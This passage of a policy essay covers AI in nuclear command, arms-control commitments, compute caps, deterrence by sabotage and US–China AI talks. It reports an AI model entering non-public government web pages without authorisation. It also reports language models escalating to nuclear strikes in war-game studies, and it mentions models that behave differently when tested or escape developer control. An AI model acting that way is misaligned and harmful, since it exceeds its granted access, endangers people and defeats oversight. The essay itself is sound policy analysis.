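| Step | Possible use of AI | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Pick out missile launches in satellite and radar data | Sunlight or a space rocket looks like an attack |
| Warning | Select which signals to report, and how urgently | Officers receive a false alarm, or no alarm at all |
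| Assessment | Combine reports to estimate who is attacking, with what and where | One corrupted source distorts the whole picture |
| Advice | List and rank possible responses | The leader never sees a better option |
| Order | Authenticate and transmit the decision | An intruder blocks or forges the order |
| Execution | Assign weapons to targets and plan their routes | Weapons hit something the leader meant to spare |

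In March 2026, the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to his command's mission, referring to the analysis of large amounts of data, not to launching weapons (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). According to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty already had older forms of AI in their command systems. Engineers can usually trace the output of an older, rule-based program to a particular rule. This is much harder with deep learning, in which software finds its own patterns in data. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers would also have to train a warning system largely on simulations.

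The Soviet false alarm of 1983, caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds, shows why the early steps in a launch decision matter. Stanislav Petrov assessed satellite warnings and had no authority to launch missiles. He rejected the warning partly because it showed only five missiles, and he doubted that the United States would start a war with so few. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the attack. He later admitted that he had been unsure of his judgement when he passed it to his superiors.

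If software had done Petrov's job, the Soviet leader would still have made the final decision, so a promise to keep that decision in human hands would have changed nothing, even if the software had passed on the satellites' report as a confirmed attack. Petrov's superiors might have rejected the report anyway, so he may not have prevented a war single-handedly, but he gave them a better basis for their judgement than the satellites did.

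### False alarms and trust in machines

AI could make false alarms rarer without reducing the risk that officers mistake one for a real attack. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days on average, and the officers on duty reject 95 per cent of them. One then gets past the officers every 20,000 days, or about 55 years. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, the officers will have less practice at spotting them and more reason to trust the system. If they now reject only half, one still gets through every 20,000 days. If they reject fewer than half, false alarms get through more often than they did with the less accurate system.

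Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's output. It probably contributed to an accident in the 2003 Iraq war, when an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile heading for the battery, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to trust that classification.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. The effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result is weak evidence of how often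 trained officers would rely too much on AI, but it suggests that training helps.

Faster analysis ought to give leaders more time to think. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and a government needs 8 minutes to confirm the attack, 5 to brief the leader and 5 to get its own missiles out of their silos. That leaves the leader 12 minutes to decide. If AI cuts confirmation to 3 minutes, the leader has 17.

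Now suppose the missile comes from a submarine near the coast and takes only 15 minutes to arrive. Without AI, the government cannot launch before the missile lands, so its leader has no reason to rush and must rely on weapons that survive the strike. With AI, the government can launch in time, but only if the leader decides within 2 minutes. The faster system makes it possible to launch on warning, but also puts pressure on the leader to do so. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) describes the risks and benefits of AI in nuclear command as heavily interconnected, and speed is a good example.

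An enemy could also corrupt the examples the software learns from, or feed false signals to the sensors once the system is in use. A country planning a surprise attack would want to hide its missiles, but a terrorist group or a third country might want to fake an attack and start a war between others. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, considers the weaknesses that make AI unsuitable for early warning inherent in the technology. Human analysts are also easy to deceive, but a trick that works on one copy of a program will usually work on every copy.

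People cause false alarms too. In November 1979, a training scenario entered the live American warning system and appeared on commanders' screens as a large Soviet attack. Software that compared the screens with the raw sensor data might have caught the mistake within seconds. A ban on AI in early warning would therefore remove some protection along with the danger.

The Soviet Union automated part of the later steps in launching nuclear weapons. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the general staff, a few officers in a deep bunker would gain the authority to launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered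 a version without the officers, but the government did not adopt it. Russian commanders have said that Perimeter still operates, though outsiders know little about its present form.

Perimeter can make a crisis safer, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. It may also satisfy a requirement for "human control", even though the people who launch the weapons are junior officers in a bunker, acting on a machine's report that all their superiors are dead.

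### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers cannot test AI in a real nuclear crisis, so some have put large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. The best-known early experiment was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight countries for 14 turns and chose from a list of actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, one beginning with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no incident.

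All five models tended to escalate, sometimes abruptly and even without provocation. Nuclear attacks were rare. The version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most erratic and once justified a nuclear strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Those models are now several generations old.

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a more demanding experiment with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

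At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The models threatened strategic nuclear attack in about three-quarters of the games, but rarely launched an all-out attack. They never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they responded to threats more often by escalating than by backing down.

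Deadlines strongly affected how GPT-5.2 played. It showed restraint in games with no fixed end and lost all of them, but it escalated sharply in games with a known final turn and won three-quarters of them. A developer who had tested it only in open-ended games might have concluded that it was too cautious to be dangerous.

Neither experiment can show how often a model would recommend nuclear war to a real government. The models had only the information the researchers gave them, and no lives depended on their choices. The rules also affect the results, since a game that rewards territory and offers dozens of ways to escalate will probably produce more escalation than one that rewards survival. Twenty-one games are enough to show that such behaviour is easy to produce, but not to estimate how likely it would be under other rules or with other models.

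Payne's games also had no human players for comparison. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American war games from the Cold War and found that officials and officers were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in play. This suggests a real difference between people and AI models, but the two groups played different games.

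In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national-security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models made many of the same choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected them more. When the researchers told a model to simulate a team of pacifists or of aggressive sociopaths, its choices barely changed. Such a model could therefore badly mislead a government that used it to predict how a particular enemy would react.

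More importantly, most of these experiments made the model a head of state, whereas armed forces are much more likely to use one as an analyst or adviser. A real command system also has several layers of officers, classified procedures and software built for one task. A more useful experiment would give experienced officers an AI adviser that is usually right, make it wrong at a critical moment, and measure how many notice before time runs out.

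### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France had policies on human control before modern chatbots appeared. In 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a person involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France adopted nearly the same words. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice.

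In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged Russia and China to make similar statements. China did so in November, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this language, which is at most politically binding. It is narrower than the Western policy because it covers only the decision itself.

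A year later, the UN General Assembly addressed the whole command system in its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that these systems will not independently initiate decisions on nuclear use. The resolution does not ban AI from these systems, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

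Mexico proposed the resolution, and the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina and Burundi. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. *Global governance of the AI-nuclear nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed it or abstained.

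France and Britain thus voted against a text that cites their own policy as a good example. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation said it opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general because it feared "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" of the technology. That fear probably influenced the American vote on the nuclear text too, but it cannot explain the French and British votes, because neither country opposed the companion resolution.

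The wording of the nuclear resolution suggests other reasons. It calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a statement nuclear powers dislike endorsing. It also asks them to publish how they keep people in control, and to discuss this in forums where a large majority of states have no nuclear weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, a commentary from the Indian think tank ORF, also describes the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the resolution's main limits. India illustrates this. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) reports that a 2026 Indian statement to the Conference on Disarmament shares the resolution's conviction that human judgement must remain central.

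States did no better at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference, which ended in May without an agreed final document. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. In early December, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep the weapons under human control. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) notes that the nuclear powers did not attend the meeting.

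Presidents Trump and Xi made the latest promise when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not mention nuclear weapons or say what counts as a major action.

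China's official news agency, Xinhua, gave a different account. Its report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes the remark on AI to Xi alone, who said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The report does not mention military decisions or present the remark as an agreement. Neither account quotes an agreed text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The two presidents had agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, where officials might settle the details.

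| Commitment | What people must control | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| British and French policy, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Britain and France |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | United States and China |
| UN resolution, 2025 | The whole command, control and communications system | 118 states, but none of the recognised nuclear powers |
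| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | "Major military actions" | United States, by Bessent's account; Xinhua mentions only human control of AI in general |

The 2026 understanding is broader than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional operations, but it is weaker because "involved" could describe an officer who presses a button when a light turns green. The simplest way for Washington and Beijing to build on their earlier promise would be to repeat the 2024 sentence in writing and add the word "informing".

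### What human control would require

People control a decision only if they have a realistic chance of deciding against the machine's recommendation. They therefore need information that has not all passed through the same software. Suppose two officers each fail to spot a false alarm one time in ten. If they work from separate data, both will miss it one time in a hundred. If they read the same AI-written summary, both may miss it almost one time in ten, so the second officer adds little protection.

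The United States has long sought to confirm an attack with two different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and ground radar. This protects against a fault in either. But if a single AI system merges the two sets of data before any officer sees them, a fault in that system can affect both. A useful rule would require officers to see each sensor's report separately before they see a combined assessment.

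Advice is harder to regulate than the final decision. The Arms Control Today editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of responses that leave out more creative solutions. If a president sees three possible strikes ranked by expected damage, choosing the smallest may feel like restraint, even though the best course might be to wait an hour and telephone Moscow. The president would still have chosen freely, and any promise about the final decision would have been kept. Human staff can narrow a leader's options in the same way, but a president can ask an adviser to defend a recommendation and knows something about that adviser's record and biases.

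Officers also need enough time and real authority to refuse. An officer who has two minutes and expects punishment for a wrong refusal is unlikely to overrule the system. In training, governments could occasionally insert false alarms into exercises and reward the officers who catch them. Nuclear powers could also remove the need for haste by giving up plans for prompt retaliation, as the editorial recommends. This would do more to protect human judgement than a rule about software.

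That step would be risky for a country that doubts its weapons could survive an attack, because every extra check takes time and gives the enemy another point to disrupt. Such a country may see strict rules about human control as a threat to its deterrent, which fits Horowitz's view that insecure nuclear powers are more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

Even a strict rule on nuclear launch decisions would not cover conventional attacks. An AI system that selects targets for conventional missiles might choose a radar station that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. Striking it would comply with the rule but could still set off the escalation through entanglement that Acton described.

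### Whether anyone could see a breach

Satellites cannot detect whether a computer in a bunker ranks options or issues orders. A country could invite inspectors, but it would have to show them how it authorises the use of nuclear weapons, which governments are extremely reluctant to reveal to rivals. The inspectors would also learn only what software was installed that day, and operators could change it afterwards. Outsiders might discover a breach only after a launch.

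An agreement to keep the final launch decision under human control should need relatively little monitoring. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring an agreement needs depends on how much a country would gain by cheating, and few leaders would gain much by secretly giving a machine the power to start a nuclear war. They would lose some of their own power and risk a catastrophic mistake. The exception is a leader who fears being killed in a first strike and wants retaliation to follow automatically. But a secret system deters nobody, so that leader has a reason to reveal it.

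Governments are more tempted to use software for warning and advice than to let it launch weapons, and this use is no easier to detect. Letting software filter the evidence might gain a government several minutes in a crisis, and its generals might see nothing wrong with it. The promises that governments are most likely to keep without inspection therefore cover the least likely danger. Verification might make promises about warning and advice more reliable, but for now other countries would have to rely mostly on published doctrine, leaks and officials' statements about their own systems.

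### The case for starting here

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in November 2026 that AI in nuclear forces may offer more room for agreement than most other questions about either AI or nuclear weapons, provided that proposals take account of how China thinks about risk. Its researchers doubt that the Cold War model of arms control can be adapted to three major nuclear powers with unresolved disputes. Concern about AI, however, has created some diplomatic momentum and has already brought modest progress on nuclear risk.

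Researchers at Perry World House also answer two common objections. The first is that AI changes too fast for any agreement to keep up. They reply that the speed at which armed forces absorb AI matters more, and is slow enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. The second is that private companies, not governments, develop much of the technology. The researchers see this as an advantage because companies' standards and testing practices are partly public, so diplomats can refer to them more easily than to a secret weapons programme.

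The first reply is reasonable for launch systems, which governments replace slowly. It is less convincing for analysis and advice, where staff can start using a new model with little new equipment. The US commander's remark in March 2026 suggests that this work is already changing. The second reply also has limits, because a public test may show that a commercial model performs well on ordinary tasks, but not how it behaves after an armed force has retrained it on secret data and connected it to a warning network.

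A more basic objection is that these pledges are easy to make and so change little. A rival learns something from a promise only if a government with bad intentions would hesitate to make it. Almost any government would promise not to let a machine start a nuclear war, whatever it planned to do with AI elsewhere in the chain. Perry World House itself observes that governments have found the scenario easy to disavow but have still not made formal commitments against it. Arms Control Today's editorial calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have no agreed definitions and no way to hold each other to account.

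The objection is largely right about the pledges made so far. No government is known to have changed a weapon, a procedure or a budget because of the Lima statement. But a promise that demands little of governments can still be useful. Officers and legislators can cite it when someone proposes a more automated system, and a government that wanted to abandon it would have to explain why. It also gives diplomats a reason to meet when they have few others. The danger is that leaders will treat the subject as settled, even though the promise hardly affects how they are warned and advised.

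Better commitments would require governments to do something they might otherwise avoid. The United States and China could each promise that their leaders will never receive a warning based only on an AI system, and that officers will always be able to see the original sensor data. Arms Control Today's editorial proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear use. Talks could begin with the principle, but discussing the details would soon involve secret information.

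Governments can also examine their own systems without waiting for a rival. In a paper listed in the European Leadership Network's *From risk to reduction*, Julia Berghofer recommends that nuclear powers regularly review the safety, security and reliability of their weapons and command systems. She suggests that Britain and France could start alone or together, then take the idea to the United States and eventually to all five recognised nuclear powers. Such reviews would not require governments to give up weapons or admit inspectors. Rivals would learn more from even a short published summary of a review, including the faults the government had found and fixed, than from another declaration that humans remain in charge.

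## Limiting the most capable AI systems

Some researchers, company employees and executives want governments to restrict the development of general AI systems, which can write software, do scientific research and plan operations, whether or not anyone puts them in a weapon. These restrictions would limit how capable AI becomes, which a rule that keeps people in charge of nuclear launches does not do. Negotiators who limited missiles knew roughly what a missile could do, but nobody can say with much confidence what the next generation of AI will be able to do, so these proposals respond to dangers that are partly guesswork.

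### How a lead in AI could unsettle deterrence

A state far ahead in AI might find a way to disarm its rivals. AI could speed up the design of sensors that find mobile missiles, software that breaks into command networks, and cheaper interceptors. A lead would matter more if AI systems took over AI research. If automated researchers worked five times as fast as people, a country that started using them six months before its rival would make two and a half years of ordinary progress in that time.

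Before a new design can threaten a submarine, armed forces have to build, test and deploy the weapon, which takes years. Missile submarines will probably stay hard to find in the meantime, but the weaker state cannot be sure of this and may act on its fear.

A government that expects a rival's new technology to leave it helpless has a reason to attack before the technology is ready. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, but decided not to attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. But the Soviet Union lived through four years of American nuclear monopoly without attacking, and built its own bomb. An AI project might be a more tempting target, because a rival could sabotage it through a computer network without killing anyone.

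Developers could also lose control of their systems. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid without orders, officials in Beijing might well mistake it for an American attack. Minor cases of unauthorized access by AI systems have already occurred. In June 2026, during an internal training exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

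A state that fears a decisive advantage wants to shrink its rival's lead, and the leader wants to keep it. But both sides lose if a system escapes its developer's control, so they have more reason to share warnings and safety methods. These incentives also depend on the size of the lead. The best Chinese models trailed American ones on benchmark scores by about 15 per cent early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent in October, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). These scores measure military power poorly and leave out models that companies keep for internal use. Still, if the gap is that narrow, China has less cause for panic and the United States has less of a lead to protect.

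### Caps on training compute

The most concrete proposal is to cap compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Chips are easier to count than ideas. Engineers measure training compute in arithmetic operations, and estimate it with a simple rule:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, so a cap of 10²⁶ would narrowly allow it. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵, but it imposes extra safety duties on models above that level rather than banning them.

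A cap at this level would mainly affect very large data centres. A centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40 per cent of that rate, would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, while one with 5,000 of the same chips would need 19 months. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on a small number of sites, although checking what the chips there are doing is much harder than counting them.

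A fixed cap would also weaken with time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a training run at the cap would produce a model that takes nine times as much compute to train today. Negotiators could lower the cap on a schedule, but it would eventually restrict computers that universities and ordinary businesses use. A limit on training also would not prevent developers from getting more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem.

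The hardest question is where to set the cap when one country has far more chips. If the leader has ten times as many as its rival, a cap just above the largest training run the rival can manage would at first restrict only the leader. If each country's cap is proportional to the chips it has now, the rival gives up its chance of catching up. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used a ratio, allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan renounced the treaty in 1934.

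### An agreed pace

Other proposals would limit how fast AI develops. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter sought the means to slow development but did not demand a pause.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. These rules would be domestic, but the United States would need similar powers over its companies to keep its side of an agreement with China. A waiting period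 is also simple enough for two countries to adopt together.

A fixed wait slows development more as automation speeds it up. The table assumes a wait of three months after each generation of models.

| Time needed to build a generation | Generations in two years with no wait | Generations in two years with the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 months | 8 | 4 |
| 1 month | 24 | 6 |

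If a country with an eight-month lead waits alone for three months, its lead falls to five, but if both countries wait, its lead stays at eight. American critics therefore have good reason to object to waiting alone, but China may object to waiting together, because an equal delay would preserve its disadvantage. Cheating would also bring an unusually large advantage. A country that secretly let automated researchers run at five times normal speed during the three-month wait would gain 15 months of ordinary progress, so by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning the agreement would need very good monitoring.

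A full pause would stop the largest training runs until researchers could show that stronger systems were safe. The parties would have to agree in advance on what would count as proof. Otherwise a country that was behind could keep finding reasons to extend the pause, and one that was ahead could declare the problem solved.

Opponents in Washington resist these proposals for several reasons. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, fears that talks with other countries will move towards global governance of AI.

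The charge of regulatory capture deserves some weight, since large companies such as Anthropic could most easily afford the tests. But who would profit at home is a separate question from whether the United States would be safer if China slowed down too.

### Shared standards and notice of incidents

Safety standards would leave both countries free to compete. Each could promise to test new models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, to protect finished models from theft, and to run risky experiments on isolated computers. At a Brookings discussion in October, covered by China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that experts from both countries compare notes on how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, and how to build an isolated computing environment that can contain it.

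James Andrew Lewis, a former US official who has negotiated with China, was asked at the same event whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI and replied, "The short answer is no." He thought the United States and China saw the risks too differently and lacked the data to negotiate arms control. He considered standards and guidelines more realistic. He seems right about numerical limits, because nobody can yet name the amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous.

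Even exchanging safety methods involves some risk. A test that shows whether a model can break into a power grid may also help its owner train one that can. Selective sharing has a precedent. During the Cold War, American scientists told their Soviet counterparts about technology that prevents the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had it too.

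Notifying each other of incidents requires even less of states. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, described two situations in which Washington or Beijing might need to call the other. In one, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants China to know that the drone's next actions are unintended. In the other, China learns that a company in a third country has trained an advanced AI system that is buying up assets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two powers have only minutes to respond.

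In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren proposed a standing body to prepare for such calls. It would agree on definitions of AI incidents, share information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. They modelled it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea. In their view, such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides see some practical value in them.

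However, a government can only report incidents it knows about. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that Australia did not learn of OpenAI's June intrusion until September. If the website had been Chinese, a hotline between Washington and Beijing would have been useless for those three months unless OpenAI had told the US government. An agreement to give notice of incidents would therefore need domestic laws requiring companies to report serious ones within hours.

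### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how rival states might restrain each other without any agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang is now head of AI at Meta. They call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction. In their account, states would sabotage a rival's aggressive bid to dominate others through AI before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage would deter any state from trying.

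The sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival might first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt a training run, then launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power or cooling systems, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the great powers can already threaten each other in this way. To make the situation more stable, they want governments to be clear about how they would escalate, and to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Their strategy also includes stopping the spread of dangerous AI and strengthening national competitiveness, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

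Sabotage differs from nuclear retaliation in several ways that affect how well it would deter.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Visible threshold | Nobody can mistake a nuclear attack on a city | Ordinary research turns into a bid for dominance gradually |
| Attribution | Sensors usually show where a missile came from | Sabotage can look like a fault, or like another country's work |
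| Survivable retaliation | Submarines can respond after an attack | The saboteur has to act before its rival succeeds |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about AI systems that improve AI with little human help. But companies automate their research gradually, and an outsider may not notice when it no longer needs people. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued against deterrence by sabotage in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence can tolerate vague thresholds and that a project with thousands of staff is hard to hide from foreign spies. Nuclear powers also leave their thresholds vague, but a government unsure whether a rival has crossed one can usually wait for more evidence, because its submarines will still be able to retaliate. A government that waits too long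 to sabotage an AI project may lose its chance.

Attribution creates a further problem. Sabotaging an American training run deters nobody if engineers blame a software bug, but if they discover that China caused the failure, the United States may retaliate. A data centre may process both military intelligence and commercial work, so an attack meant to stop a training run could look like the start of a war. The saboteur could explain its intent privately, but this would help only if the victim believed it.

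The best-known example of such sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged around a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges in about 2009. The United States and Israel are suspected of creating it, but neither has officially admitted responsibility. Iran replaced the machines and went on expanding its programme. An AI developer could similarly recover by keeping copies of a half-trained model at several sites. Supporters can reply that a delay is enough if it lets rivals catch up, but states might then have to repeat the attack every few months. This arrangement could become a permanent covert conflict, unlike nuclear deterrence, which succeeds when nobody carries out the threat.

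A simple calculation shows another weakness. Let q be the chance that a rival's project will lead to a disaster for the state considering sabotage, L the loss from that disaster, s the chance that sabotage prevents it, and C the cost of sabotage, including possible retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile if:

s × q × L > C

With L at 100, s at one half and C at 5, a government would act once it thought the danger was above 10 per cent. If C were 20, the threshold would rise to 40 per cent. A low C therefore makes the threat of sabotage credible, but it also encourages attacks on projects that are probably harmless. Better protection for data centres lowers s, which makes such attacks less tempting and weakens the deterrent.

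In the ABM Treaty, the superpowers chose to stay exposed to each other's retaliation. Few governments would agree to leave their data centres open to attack, because the same buildings serve banks and hospitals. Sabotage is more plausible as a way to enforce a limit that both sides have accepted. A compute cap, for example, would give them the clear threshold that mutual assured AI malfunction lacks.

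### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume them, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. He also told CNBC that Washington could hold these talks because it was "in the lead". Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities, which also gives Beijing reason to be careful about what it shares.

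Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York on 20 September 2026. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks (每日经济新闻, *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). Later that week, Xi visited Washington and the two presidents agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

Both governments published short statements. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. China's foreign ministry described the dialogue and the channel in almost the same way but still called the technology AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new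 AI safety* (2026) called the ministry's one-page statement "light on details". The governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

Neither text defines an incident. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was also unclear what the notifications would contain. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). That still leaves a lot to judgement. For example, the theft of model software might threaten a country's security, but that country would probably not want to tell its main rival.

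Staffing and response times are just as vague. In November, Bessent spoke of prompt warnings, but neither government has published a deadline or named the office that would answer a call. EconoTimes reports that no public document specifies what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, a technical accident could look like an attack. The 1988 US–Soviet agreement on missile launches is much more precise on all these points.

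The two governments could make specific commitments about AI accidents, such as reporting within two hours any AI system that enters the other country's computers without permission, and keeping someone on duty who can understand the report. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, proposes that they start by sharing limited information about incidents that are already public. This would be easier, and would let officials practise before they had to discuss secrets.

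It is unclear whether the November session took place. In October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to give a date or say whether senior officials would attend, and referred a reporter to the responsible department (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. A week later, the governments had not announced a date for a separate session. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. By early December, neither government appeared to have published a report of a working session between officials.

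The two countries also disagree about where such talks should lead. China wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, as a foreign ministry spokesman repeated in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on its security risks (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). An incident channel can work despite this disagreement because it needs only two governments and restricts neither, but a cap or an agreed pace probably could not.

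### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. In November 2026, the most powerful one Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called a second-tier chip. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

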